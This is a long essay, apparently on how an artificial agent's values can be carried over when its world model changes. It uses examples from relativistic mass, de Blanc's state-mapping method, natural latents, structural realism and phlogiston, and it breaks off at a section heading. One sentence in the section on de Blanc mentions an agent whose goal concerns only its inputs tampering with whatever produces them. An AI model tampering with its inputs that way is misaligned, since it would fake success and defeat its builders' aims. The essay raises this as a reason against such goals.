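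These verdicts seem about right. Newton said many true things about mass, and his theory as a whole was false, but no single principle has to account for that. The verdicts are also less drastic than those of Lewis's rule for several equally good candidates, under which "mass" would name nothing and even the sentence about two bodies at the same speed would be mistaken.

### An agent that wants 2.2 kilograms

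Suppose an agent learned Newtonian physics and wants a certain laboratory to contain at least 2.2 kg of mass. The laboratory contains a single body at rest with a mass of 2.5 kg. Proper and relativistic mass are equal for a body at rest, so the agent has what it wants whichever of the two "mass" refers to.

The body then bursts into two pieces, each with a proper mass of 1 kg, which fly apart in opposite directions at 0.6 of the speed of light. Before they reach the walls, their proper masses add up to 2 kg, while their relativistic masses, 1.25 kg each, add up to 2.5 kg. The agent has therefore lost what it wanted if "mass" means proper mass, but not if it means relativistic mass. By Field's rule, "there is at least 2.2 kg of mass here" is now neither true nor false, so a utility function that scores the laboratory by whether that sentence is true assigns it no score.

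A third quantity is the invariant mass, which physicists assign to a whole system as well as to its parts. It is called invariant because every observer calculates the same value. With the speed of light set to 1, it is √(E² − p²), where E is the system's total energy and p its total momentum. The pieces have a total energy of 2.5, and their momenta, 0.75 in opposite directions, cancel out. So the invariant mass of the pair is 2.5 kg, half a kilogram more than the sum of the pieces' proper masses.

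An observer riding on one of the pieces would measure different values for some of these quantities. She would see the other piece recede at about 0.88 of the speed of light, at which speed the factor is 2.125.

| Quantity | Observer at rest in the laboratory | Observer riding on one piece |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the proper masses | 2 kg | 2 kg |
| Sum of the relativistic masses | 2.5 kg | 3.125 kg |
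| Invariant mass of the pair | 2.5 kg | 2.5 kg |

If the agent had wanted at least 3 kg of relativistic mass, it would also have had to say according to whom.

A cautious agent could require enough mass on every reading of "mass". Two pieces of 1.1 kg at the same speed would be enough, because their proper masses total 2.2 kg and the other totals are larger. This works when more mass is always better, but it fails if the agent also wants no more than 2.3 kg. At that speed the larger total is always 1.25 times the smaller, so no pair of equal pieces keeps both between 2.2 and 2.3 kg.

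The agent might do better to ask why it wanted the mass. If it wanted material to build with, the sum of the proper masses is closer to what it was after, since it can't build with the energy of the flying pieces. If it wanted the laboratory's contents to weigh down a scale, it should include the energy as well. Under Newton's physics, the agent had no reason to choose between these two quantities.

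### How physicists settled their usage

Many people liked relativistic mass because it made Einstein's physics look like a small revision of Newton's. Defining mass as energy divided by c² preserves Newton's equation for momentum but not his equation that force is mass times acceleration, although, as the physicist Strassler explains, both seem at first to survive. When the 1 kg body is moving at 0.6 of the speed of light, accelerating it sideways takes 1.25 times the force that Newton would predict, and accelerating it forwards takes 1.25³, or about 1.95, times the predicted force, so no single number measures the body's resistance to being pushed.

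Physicists have mostly given up the term "relativistic mass". Vargas (2009), in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del "masa relativística"*, observes that rest mass seems to have replaced it in physics, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics defines mass in special relativity as rest mass. But Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, collects textbook definitions of mass as resistance to acceleration and thinks it "exceedingly obvious" that relativity has two masses, just as it has two times.

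Physicists lost little by changing their usage, because relativistic mass is energy in different units and they can still talk about energy. The change fits Papineau's advice to leave an imprecise definition alone until it makes the reference indeterminate, and then to tighten it.

But even if "mass" means proper mass, as the tighter definition says, the agent still has to choose between the sum of the pieces' proper masses and the proper mass of the pair. In Newtonian physics these are the same quantity, because the mass of a system is the sum of the masses of its parts. Suppose the agent adopts whatever physicists now mean by "mass". Then it would have wanted something else if they had settled on relativistic mass, even though the facts about the laboratory would have been the same.

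### Objections to Field

Physicists chose in the twentieth century to use "mass" for proper mass, but that choice can't have fixed what the word referred to in the seventeenth. So the current meaning of "mass" doesn't show that Newton meant proper mass all along. If physicists had chosen relativistic mass instead, the same reasoning would show that he meant relativistic mass.

A better argument for proper mass is that Newton's mistake was about velocity. In one second of laboratory time, the 1 kg body travels 0.6 of a light-second. Moving clocks run slow, so a clock on the body measures only 0.8 of a second. The body therefore covers 0.75 of a light-second for each second on that clock, and multiplying its proper mass by this velocity gives 0.75, the correct momentum. So perhaps Newton referred to proper mass in both of his principles and was wrong only about velocity. But the indeterminacy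 remains, because Newton thought all good clocks agreed, and nothing he said settles which clock his "velocity" relied on. With two candidates for each word, there are four ways to read his definition of momentum. Two make it true and two make it false, so the definition is still neither true nor false.

Max Jammer, a historian of physics, favoured the opposite simplification. *The Newtonian Limit* reports his view that proper mass is just a particular case of relativistic mass. This is true in the sense that the two are equal for a body at rest, but Newton was also talking about moving bodies, for which they differ.

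Feyerabend would say that Newton's "mass" refers to neither quantity. Classical mass is a property of the body alone, whereas relativistic mass also depends on the observer, and a Newtonian who accepted either quantity as what he had meant would have to give up some of his principles. He would, but if Newton's "mass" refers to nothing, then Newton said nothing true when he said that the Sun has more mass than the Earth. That seems implausible, since the sentence is true on both of Field's readings and astronomers relied on it successfully for centuries.

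A more sympathetic critic might think that Field gives up too soon. Newton may have referred to relativistic mass when he defined momentum and to proper mass when he said that mass doesn't change. Philip Kitcher's idea of a reference potential allows this, and it would make more of Newton's sentences true. This reading would help a historian explain why Newton succeeded in one calculation and failed in another, but it wouldn't help the agent, which has one sentence about 2.2 kg and no surrounding calculation to show which quantity it meant.

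## Formal methods for mapping an old model onto a new one

De Blanc proposed a method for artificial agents that compares how the old and new models behave. It gives each state of the new model the utility of whichever old states behave most like it. This avoids the question, asked by philosophers of reference, of what a person's old words stood for.

De Blanc's opening example is an agent that uses classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature. It calculates temperature from the movement of atoms, then adopts a quantum ontology that may not include atoms. One solution is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its ontology changes. De Blanc rejects this because people build such agents to change the world, and an agent whose goal concerns only its inputs may tamper with whatever produces them.

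### De Blanc's method

The method applies to models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent observes something that depends on the new state. Chance can affect both the new state and the observation.

1. Write each model as tables of probabilities. For each action x, the table Tˣ gives the chance of moving from any state to any other. The table A gives the chance of each observation in each state. A subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new.
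2. Look for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map, φ⁻¹, that runs from old states to new ones. The second map need not be an exact inverse of the first.
3. Choose the two maps so that each model predicts the other as well as possible. To predict an action's result in the new model, translate the new state into old ones with φ, apply the old table T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to the new table T₁ˣ. The observations should match too, and all of this should also work in the other direction.
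4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities. Mathematicians write this as U∘φ, which means applying φ first and then the old utility function U.

De Blanc measures mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P is the true distribution and Q is the approximation, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, P and Q, is zero if they are identical. If a coin is fair (P) and a forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.9 (Q), the divergence of Q from P is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. If the forecaster gives no chance to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite.

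The maps should make this total as small as possible, where each D adds up the divergences for all the starting states:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹).

De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each observation term, which makes the tables impossible to multiply. The version above follows his description in words.

### Four places that turn out to be five

An agent believes it is in a corridor of four places. It can step left or right, and a step into either end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places.

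De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none is left. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent gives one old place a utility of 1 and the others 0, that place's row is the translated utility function. The agent wanted to be at old place 4, so new place 5 gets 1 and every other new place gets 0. The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

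If the agent had wanted to stand second from the left, new place 2 would get a utility of 1 and the new middle would get 0.503. The agent would walk to new place 2, which seems reasonable, but it would also prefer a guaranteed place in the middle to an even chance of new place 2 or an end. Nothing in its original goal supports that preference.

The 0.503 comes from hedging a prediction. The new middle is two steps from each end, unlike any old place. If φ treated it entirely as old place 2, the old model would falsely predict that one step left reaches the end. Treating it entirely as old place 3 leads to the same mistake on the right. With the published maps, the old model assigns a probability of only about 0.35 to the true result of a step left from the middle, but a probability of zero would make the divergence infinite.

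Field's rule might give the new middle no score, just as it gave none to the laboratory after the body burst. De Blanc's method always gives a score, which an agent needs in order to act, but the score can look more meaningful than it is.

### Limits of the method

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only small finite models, because the search becomes impractical for large ones, and he leaves continuous models and changes of sensors to others. The search also found several local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change improves, and the agent's values could depend on which one is used.

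He also observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting state. This holds at the ends, but an agent that starts in the new middle returns there with a probability of only 0.276. It is more likely to end up in new place 2, or in new place 4.

The map also leaves out why the agent valued a state. Suppose the agent wants to be as far as possible from the draughts at both ends. In the old corridor, places 2 and 3 were equally good, so it gave each a utility of 1. Adding their rows gives all three inner places of the new corridor a utility of 1, apart from rounding. But the middle is now the best place to stand, because it is two steps from either draught. If the agent had recorded its reason as a rule about distance from the nearest end, it could have applied that rule to the new corridor without a map.

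De Blanc recommended finding out how people reinterpret their values when their ontologies change, partly because builders of agents that pursue human values would need to know.

### When two theories are equivalent

Logicians have exact standards for when two theories are the same theory in different vocabularies. A strict one is definitional equivalence. Chen and Meadows (2025), in *Teasing Definitional Equivalence and Bi-Interpretability Apart*, describe it as holding when translating from either theory to the other and back gives exactly what one started with.

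For example, one theory of dates might use only "before" and another only "no later than". "No later than" means "before or on the same date", and "before" means "no later than, and on a different date". Translating "before" into the second theory and back gives "before or on the same date, and on a different date", which is equivalent to "before".

Logicians also use two weaker standards, and *Testing definitional equivalence of theories via automorphism groups* (2022) notes that definitionally equivalent theories meet both. One is bi-interpretability, in which translating from one theory to the other and back gives a copy with the same structure as the original, and a definable way of matching the two. Chen and Meadows give a pair of theories that are bi-interpretable but not definitionally equivalent. They think that for most mathematical purposes, bi-interpretability is good evidence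 that two theories are equivalent. It is probably enough for translating values too, since a person could use the matching to find whatever they cared about in the copy.

The other weaker standard is Morita equivalence, which lets a theory define new kinds of object. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) explains that the philosophers Barrett and Halvorson proposed it because definitional equivalence can't handle theories about different kinds of thing. For example, one geometry might mention only points while another mentions points and lines. A geometer can restate the second in terms of the first by treating a line as a pair of points, and counting two pairs as the same line when all their points lie on a single line. *Morita Equivalence* (2015) finds definitional equivalence too strict and categorical equivalence, which compares the overall pattern of two theories' models, too liberal.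 It places Morita equivalence between them.

Even the looser standards rule out some translations. A propositional theory contains only whole sentences, such as "it is raining", and does not refer to objects. *Bicategories, Biequivalence, and Bi-Interpretability* (2020) includes a proof that no such theory is Morita equivalent to a theory with an uncountable model, such as a theory of all the points on a line.

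A full translation would have to define every term in each theory using the other's vocabulary, and the definitions would have to turn the laws of each theory into laws of the other. Theories on either side of a scientific revolution can't meet this standard because their laws conflict. Many theories in physics also have no formulation in the logic this standard requires.

Value translation needs less than this, because the agent only has to define the old terms that its values use in the new vocabulary. (Lewis used the Ramsey sentence for the opposite purpose, to define new terms by means of old ones.) In the corridor, "the right end" is easy to define as the place where stepping right doesn't move the agent. The old second place has two good definitions, "one step from the left end" and "two steps from the right end". Both picked out the same place in the old corridor, but in the new one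 the first picks out place 2 and the second picks out the middle. Logic can show this difference, but the old model gave the agent no reason to prefer either definition.

### Concepts that are sure to carry over

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that certain concepts will translate into any new model that meets some fairly simple conditions. These concepts are latent variables, which a model uses to explain observations but which nobody observes directly. For example, people can't observe the bias of a die, so they infer it from the rolls.

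Suppose Alice has the old model, Bob has the new one, and both make predictions about two things, X₁ and X₂. The theorem uses three conditions.

- **Agreement:** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** Each of their latent variables explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Once Bob knows the value of his, learning X₁ tells him nothing more about X₂, and the same goes for Alice and hers.
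- **Redundancy:** Alice can work out her latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Given agreement and mediation, Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if redundancy holds. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could then, in principle, calculate hers. That function runs from new to old, as de Blanc's φ does.

The proof starts from the case where X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's variable, which makes it part of the information they share. Bob's variable contains all of that information, so it determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each of them determines her variable, which is the redundancy condition.

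Temperature comes close to meeting these conditions. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, measuring either of two well-separated portions gives the temperature almost exactly. Once the temperature is known, the details of one portion give almost no further information about the other. So if de Blanc's classical agent adopts a quantum model that makes the same predictions about the two portions and explains the connection between them, temperature is very nearly a function of something in the new model. The agent still has to find that function.

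The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again with that coin. The two batches usually have the same majority, so knowing the first leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the second, compared with one bit for a fair toss. The theorem implies that someone who knew only the coin's exact bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

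Many concepts don't meet the theorem's conditions. For example, the heights of two sisters are correlated, but no quantity that can be worked out from either height alone explains the whole correlation. The requirement that the old and new theories agree in their predictions is also demanding, because new theories often replace old ones by predicting something different. The theorem therefore covers only the parts of the world that the old theory got right.

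Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees that a translation preserves information, not reasons. Suppose that all the town's blessed wells had been clean and all its other wells dirty. "Home to a spirit" and "clean" would then have carried the same information, so the first would translate perfectly into the second by this standard, but the people who loved the spirits would not accept the translation as perfect.

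Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends this approach to whole systems of concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares such a system to the notebooks at an information desk, where a clerk fetches every notebook relevant to a visitor's questions. Organising the notebooks well keeps the pile small. For example, a single notebook on differential equations can serve questions about both fluids and populations. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result.

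Two systems that are less than perfectly organised can match more loosely. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes pairs of systems in which a small group of concepts in one determines each concept in the other. A value that used one old concept might then need several new ones. His clearest example involves biased dice, and he would like less artificial ones. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski adds that both theories assume the two agents already share a few variables.

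### Splitting and merging by rule

A conference paper, *How are scientific concepts birthed?* (2026), proposes a logical rule for conceptual change. If a term has one property under one set of assumptions and another property under a second set, the rule gives the term both. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz treated "local time", a quantity that depends on a body's speed and position, as a mathematical artifice. But local time helped produce a correct formula for starlight as seen from the moving Earth, so the rule classes it as both artificial and empirical. Einstein came to regard it simply as time. The rule only adds properties, so it can't remove "artificial", split a concept or eliminate one.

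Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, offers a method that can redraw a concept's boundaries. His examples include Pluto, which astronomers no longer count as a planet, and Venus, which the Greeks at first took for two bodies. He treats concepts as parts of an agent's total record of experience, divided so that the agent can recover any part from the whole and the remaining parts. He measures each part by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If a record I splits into P₁ and P₂, the cost of the split is

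K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I).

Suppose a wine merchant's records take 1,000 bits to describe, and separate files for reds and whites take 600 and 500. Together the two files take 100 bits more than the undivided records, because of whatever they repeat or add. The merchant then starts selling rosé. If describing the new records takes 40 extra bits given the file on whites and 90 given the file on reds, Hu's rule would, roughly, put rosé with the whites. A better way of describing the records might later move it.

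Merging happens when one concept describes nearly everything better than its rivals. Hu suggests building that concept into the agent's background knowledge and starting again with new concepts for what is left, although he has no general theory of merging. He also proves that some records can't be redivided in the way his method requires. No program can calculate K in general, so in practice the method relies on estimates, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text. Putting everything into one concept and leaving the other empty adds almost no overhead, so low overhead alone doesn't show that a split is useful.

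The method also doesn't account for what people want from a concept. For example, a customer who reacts badly to red grapes needs the merchant to keep rosé with the reds, no matter how many bits grouping it with the whites would save.

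## What abandoned theories leave behind

The formal methods start with both the old model and the new one. People who hold a value today have only the old one, and they may want to know which parts of it are likely to last. The history of science offers some evidence, which philosophers have argued over for decades because it also bears on whether anyone should believe current theories.

### Laudan's argument

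Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least roughly true and that their central terms refer to real things. Their main reason is the no-miracles argument, Putnam's claim that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981) replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* with a list of twelve theories that succeeded even though, as far as anyone can now tell, their central terms referred to nothing. The list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medieval medicine, phlogiston, and the ether, a medium that physicists thought filled all space and carried light.

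The ether is his best case. In the wave theory of the early nineteenth-century French physicist Augustin Fresnel, light is a vibration of the ether, much as sound is a vibration of the air. The theory explained reflection, refraction and polarization. It also led to the surprising prediction that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and experimenters found the spot. James Clerk Maxwell, whose own theory of light came later, said that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics.

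Laudan adds that theories about real things often fail. Most eighteenth-century chemists gave up on atoms because the atomic theory of the time explained so little, and the theory of continental drift had little success for about thirty years. So he denies both that success shows that a theory's terms refer and that reference explains success. He guesses that for every successful theory whose terms refer, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose terms do not.

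According to the pessimistic induction, today's central scientific terms will probably turn out to refer to nothing, like those of abandoned theories. If so, a value stated in those terms is in the same danger as the town's value of blessed wells.

### Objections to the list

Critics complain that Laudan picked his cases to suit his argument. Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, cites Ludwig Fahrbach's estimate that scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list over a century ago, when they had done only the first 5 per cent of all scientific work to date. The complaint about the sample is fair, though recent theories have also had less time to fail.

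Mizrahi tried to draw a better sample. He searched two Oxford dictionaries, of physics and chemistry, and a companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". From the 1,046 entries he found, he picked 40 at random. Scientists still accept 32 of the 40, they have abandoned three, and he counts five as debated. (One of the five is "jumping genes", which biologists have accepted for decades, so his count is if anything a little low.)

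Mizrahi's sample favors surviving terms because a modern dictionary mostly contains modern ones. A chemist sampling a dictionary in 1780 would have found phlogiston among the accepted terms. Many of Mizrahi's entries, such as "oxidation" and "energy transfer", are also not the sort of hidden entity that Laudan had in mind. A fairer test would sample reference books from 1780 or 1850 and count how many of their entries survive. K. Brad Wray called an earlier sample of Mizrahi's preliminary, and this one seems preliminary too.

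Others object that Laudan counted success too generously. He calls a theory successful if it has explained a variety of things and made predictions that came true. Many realists now also require that the theory belong to a mature science and have predicted something new. This probably removes the humours from the list, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) counts the ether theory of light and the caloric theory of heat as meeting the stricter standard. Laudan also points out that some realists define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones as special cases, which makes it true by definition that mature sciences preserve their theories.

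A long list of successful but false theories is compatible with success being a sign of truth. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 theories are true, that every true theory succeeds, and that one in ten of the false ones succeeds by luck. Then 95 of the 145 successful theories are false. Success is still good evidence, because it raises the chance that a theory is true from one in twenty to about one in three. But nobody knows the real proportion of true theories, and the realists' argument from success depends on that number as much as the pessimists' argument does.

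Laudan's narrower point still holds despite these objections. If even a few theories made startling, correct predictions while their central terms referred to nothing, something other than reference must explain those successes, and it might explain others too.

A realist could still hold that "ether" referred to something. Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg, in *In defense of convergent realism* (1982), argued that terms from abandoned theories may refer, and suggested that "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field all along. Laudan replied that on this view almost no term could fail to refer. Papineau had the same worry about phlogiston.

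### From Fresnel to Maxwell

In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall proposed that both sides of the debate over scientific realism were partly right. Physicists abandoned the ether but kept Fresnel's equations for reflected light.

Suppose light strikes a sheet of glass at a right angle. The glass has a refractive index *n* of 1.5, meaning light travels 1.5 times as fast in empty space as in the glass. Let the incoming wave have height 1, the reflected wave height *r*, and the wave inside the glass height *t*. Fresnel reasoned about the ether roughly as follows.

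1. The ether on one side of the surface moves with the ether on the other, so 1 + *r* = *t*.
2. No energy is lost. A wave carries energy in proportion to the ether's density, the wave's speed and the square of its height. Fresnel took the ether in glass to be *n*² times as dense, and the wave there is *n* times slower, so 1 − *r*² = *nt*².
3. Dividing the second equation by the first gives 1 − *r* = *nt*, and so *r* = (1 − *n*)/(1 + *n*).

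For this glass, *r* is −0.5/2.5, or −0.2. The minus sign means the reflected wave is upside down. A wave's energy is proportional to the square of its height, so the glass reflects 0.04, or 4 per cent, of the light.

In Maxwell's theory, light is a wave in the electric and magnetic fields. Both fields have to match across the surface, which gives 1 + *r* = *t* for the electric field and 1 − *r* = *nt* for the magnetic field. These are the equations that Fresnel reached, so the share of light reflected is again 4 per cent. The two theories also agree when light strikes at a slant, and both give about 9 per cent for unpolarized light at 60 degrees from the perpendicular. But *t* was the movement of a substance in Fresnel's theory, and in Maxwell's it is the strength of a field.

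Maxwell still believed in an ether. Physicists gave it up in the decades after Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity, but they didn't have to change the equations for how light behaves when it meets glass.

Worrall concluded that the continuity between the theories is "one of form or structure, not of content". Structural realism is the view that a theory's account of relations survives and deserves belief, while its account of the things related may not. Worrall found the idea in Henri Poincaré, who thought that old theories had captured true relations between objects that would always be hidden from us. This would explain why Fresnel's theory succeeded even if there is no ether.

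Part of the old theory has no counterpart in the later one. Physicists had views about how dense the ether was and how far it could be compressed. Laudan observes that a later theory can't assign a value to a quantity that doesn't occur in its language, so none of those views could survive even as an approximation. A structural realist can accept this, since the density of the ether was part of the theory's content rather than its structure. It is harder to say whether the survival of equations is evidence about nature. Stemeroff (2022) takes up the worry that scientists may keep old equations simply because doing so is practical.

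### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a different problem. Bertrand Russell had claimed that we learn only the structure of the physical world from science, and Newman argued that this claim has almost no content.

Suppose Ann is the mother of Bea and Carl, and Bea is the mother of Dot and Ed. The structure of this family is the pattern of who is related to whom, leaving out who they are and what the relation is. We can number any five pebbles and define a relation R that holds between pebbles 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and 2 and 5, and between no others. The pebbles, related by R, have exactly the same structure as Ann's family.

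R counts as a real relation in standard logic, where a relation is just a set of ordered pairs and every such set exists. Five pebbles form 25 ordered pairs, counting each pebble paired with itself, so there are 2²⁵ relations among them, or more than 33 million. For any pattern that five things can have, at least one of these relations has it. *Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma* (2013) states the general result that one can copy any mathematical structure onto the world, provided the world contains enough things.

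If we learn only that some hidden objects have a certain structure under some relation or other, we learn nothing about them except how many there must be. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman applied this point in 1985 to a theory's Ramsey sentence, which replaces the theory's new words with variables. If the theory is consistent and all its observable predictions are true, then its Ramsey sentence is true, as long as there are enough objects. A structural realist who believes only the Ramsey sentence of Fresnel's theory would then believe that its predictions are right and that there are enough objects, which an opponent of realism could also accept.

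Several replies try to put back what the objection takes out.

Pierre Cruse, and Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, point out that Newman's objection works only if variables replace every word that applies to hidden things. A structural realist can keep words that apply to both hidden and visible things, such as "extended". The Ramsey sentence in the two-hormone example of Lewis's method kept "releases" and "makes", so five pebbles can't satisfy it, because they don't make a liver store sugar. Demopoulos answers that the sentence still adds only a claim about the number of objects to the theory's observable content.

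Melia and Saatsi also suggest restoring content with phrases such as "it is physically necessary that". It isn't physically necessary that pebble 1 bears R to pebble 2, because we chose the pairs ourselves. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, objects that their suggestion amounts to limiting which relations count, a solution they had rejected.

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, separates two readings of Russell's claim. If we know only that some relation has the structure, we know only about the number of objects. But we might know the structure of the relations that actually hold between the objects, without knowing which objects they are. That would be substantial knowledge, and Lutz thinks it is what structural realism claims we have. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, also denies that Newman showed structural claims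 to be uninformative. These replies seem right about what structural realists want to say, but structural realists still need to explain how a speaker singles out the actual relations without describing them. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, reports that critics often complain that the replies to Newman give up the spirit of structural realism.

Worrall is usually read as saying that structure is all we can know. James Ladyman and Steven French hold instead that structure is what there fundamentally is, a view philosophers call ontic structural realism. On their view, structure is more than sets of pairs, because it includes what depends on what and what would happen if things were different. For example, Newton used the Earth's tidal pull to explain why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. Physicists have since replaced his theory of gravity,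 but they still accept that explanation and what it implies about how the Moon would behave in other circumstances. The pebbles have no such structure, since moving one does nothing to the others. Ladyman therefore thinks that Newman's problem doesn't arise for his view. But the view commits him to necessity in nature, which many mathematically minded philosophers would rather avoid.

### Keeping the parts that worked

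Selective realists keep the parts of a theory that produced its successes and drop the parts that didn't contribute, rather than dividing the theory into structure and content. Stathis Psillos concedes that past theories were strictly false, but he thinks realists have to show that they were approximately true, meaning that the world they described resembles the actual one in its most central or relevant features.

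Psillos and Philip Kitcher are the best-known selective realists, and they disagree about the ether. Kitcher counts it as idle. Psillos thinks Fresnel needed it, but only as something to carry light waves. The electromagnetic field carries them, so on this view "ether" referred to the field, and the belief that it was a material substance was not essential.

Saatsi (2005) offers a further version, which keeps the properties that were responsible for a theory's success and that quite different things could have. In the glass example, one such property might be that the wave matches across the surface. Both a vibrating substance and an electric field can have this property.

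Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that selective realists pick out the successful parts of a theory only in hindsight. A useful rule must identify those parts while scientists still hold the theory, and scientists' own judgements have a poor record. Maxwell and the biologist August Weismann each considered indispensable a part of his theory that his successors dropped. Maxwell ended his treatise on electricity by insisting that energy travelling between two bodies must be in some material medium on the way. Weismann argued in 1892 that the body's cells could differ only if they received different parts of the hereditary material. Biologists now think that nearly all of a person's cells carry the same genes but use different ones.

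Three or four quotations are a small sample, and Stanford chose them, so the complaint against Laudan's list applies here too. A selective realist might also say that we should look at the derivations and ignore what scientists say about them. But a careful reader of Fresnel's derivation in 1830 would have kept the density of the ether, because step 2 uses it.

That reader could usefully have varied the assumption about the ether in glass. If it has the same density as the ether outside but is less stiff, the same reasoning gives an *r* of +0.2, and the glass still reflects 4 per cent of the light. Varying an assumption can show, without help from later physics, that a result doesn't depend on it. It wouldn't have shown that the ether itself was dispensable, because both versions assume one.

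### Whether surviving equations preserve a value

In 1880, a lens maker might want each surface of his lenses to reflect no more than 4 per cent of the light. A mother whose son has emigrated to Australia might take comfort in the thought that one unbroken substance joins her to him.

Laudan's argument implies that neither of them should base a value on the ether. The lens maker never did, since he can state his aim in terms of light and glass. The advice doesn't help the mother, who already has a son in Australia and already values something that depends on the ether.

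A structural realist would tell the lens maker and the mother to keep the equations. The lens maker needs nothing more, but the mother cared about the substance between two places, and the equations survived because they hold whether or not that substance exists. An ontic structural realist would add that what happens to her son can still affect her, as when he sends a telegram. If that sort of connection comforted her, she still has it.

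A selective realist like Psillos would tell her that the ether was the electromagnetic field, which does extend from her house to Australia. She might accept the field as near enough or find it a poor substitute. She can't settle this with physics, because selective realists keep the parts of a theory that contributed to its predictions, and the comfort she took in the ether wasn't one of them.

If Stanford is right, she also couldn't have found out in 1880 which part of the ether theory would last, since even Maxwell had got it wrong. But she could have written down what she valued about being joined to her son, which would have been more useful to her later than any guess about physics.

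Sometimes an equation still predicts accurately after scientists have rejected what even its numbers were thought to describe. Stanford's example is Francis Galton's law of ancestral inheritance. Galton held that each ancestor contributes hereditary material directly to a descendant, with the two parents together supplying a half, the four grandparents a quarter, the eight great-grandparents an eighth, and so on. The law still predicts how traits such as height are distributed on average in a population that mates freely and isn't under selection, but geneticists no longer think its fractions describe how inheritance works.

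Suppose a woman in 1900 was proud that, according to Galton's law, her great-grandmother, a famous singer, had given her 1/64 of her hereditary material directly. According to current genetics, about an eighth of her DNA comes from the singer on average, and all of it reached her through her parents. She could reasonably be prouder, because the share is eight times as large, or less proud, because none of it came to her directly. Galton's law would predict her family's heights equally well whichever way her pride changed.

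## Case studies of two eliminated substances, phlogiston and caloric

Philosophers usually list phlogiston and caloric together among things that turned out not to exist, but the details of how scientists abandoned them are more useful to someone whose values depend on an old theory. Chemists dropped the word "phlogiston" but kept many of the facts they had stated with it. Physicists replaced "caloric" with three quantities they still use, each of which took over part of its role.

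### What phlogiston explained

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl (d. 1734) gave the name "phlogiston" to a material that he thought all combustible things contain. According to *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2017), Stahl held that phlogiston escapes during burning and during calcination, in which a heated metal turns into a powder that chemists called a calx.

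Stahl had experiments to support this. Molten tin forms an ash on its surface, and stirring in a little oil, resin or fat turns the ash back into tin. He inferred that the oil had given its phlogiston to the ash. Chemists also mixed vitriolic acid (now called sulphuric acid), which doesn't burn, with powdered charcoal, which does. They got sulphur, which burns even more readily than charcoal, so something inflammable seemed to have passed from the charcoal to the acid.

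Phlogiston accounted for other familiar facts too. In the theory, a flame in a closed vessel goes out because the air can take up only so much phlogiston, and plants keep the air outdoors from filling up by removing it. Metals are all shiny and easy to hammer into shape, while their calxes are dull powders. Phlogistonists explained this by saying that every metal is an earth combined with phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry offered no replacement for this explanation. This Kuhn loss lasted until physicists explained the shared properties of metals by the electrons that move freely inside them.

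The problem for the phlogiston theory was weight. A hundred grams of mercury makes about 108 grams of red calx, although the mercury has supposedly lost phlogiston. Stahl offered several explanations, including that a calx is heavier because it is denser, but Robert Boyle already knew that calxes are less dense than metals. In 1764 the chemist Chardenon proposed that phlogiston makes bodies lighter, and a critic replied that every astronomer and physicist who believed in universal gravitation would be against him.

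### How Lavoisier replaced it

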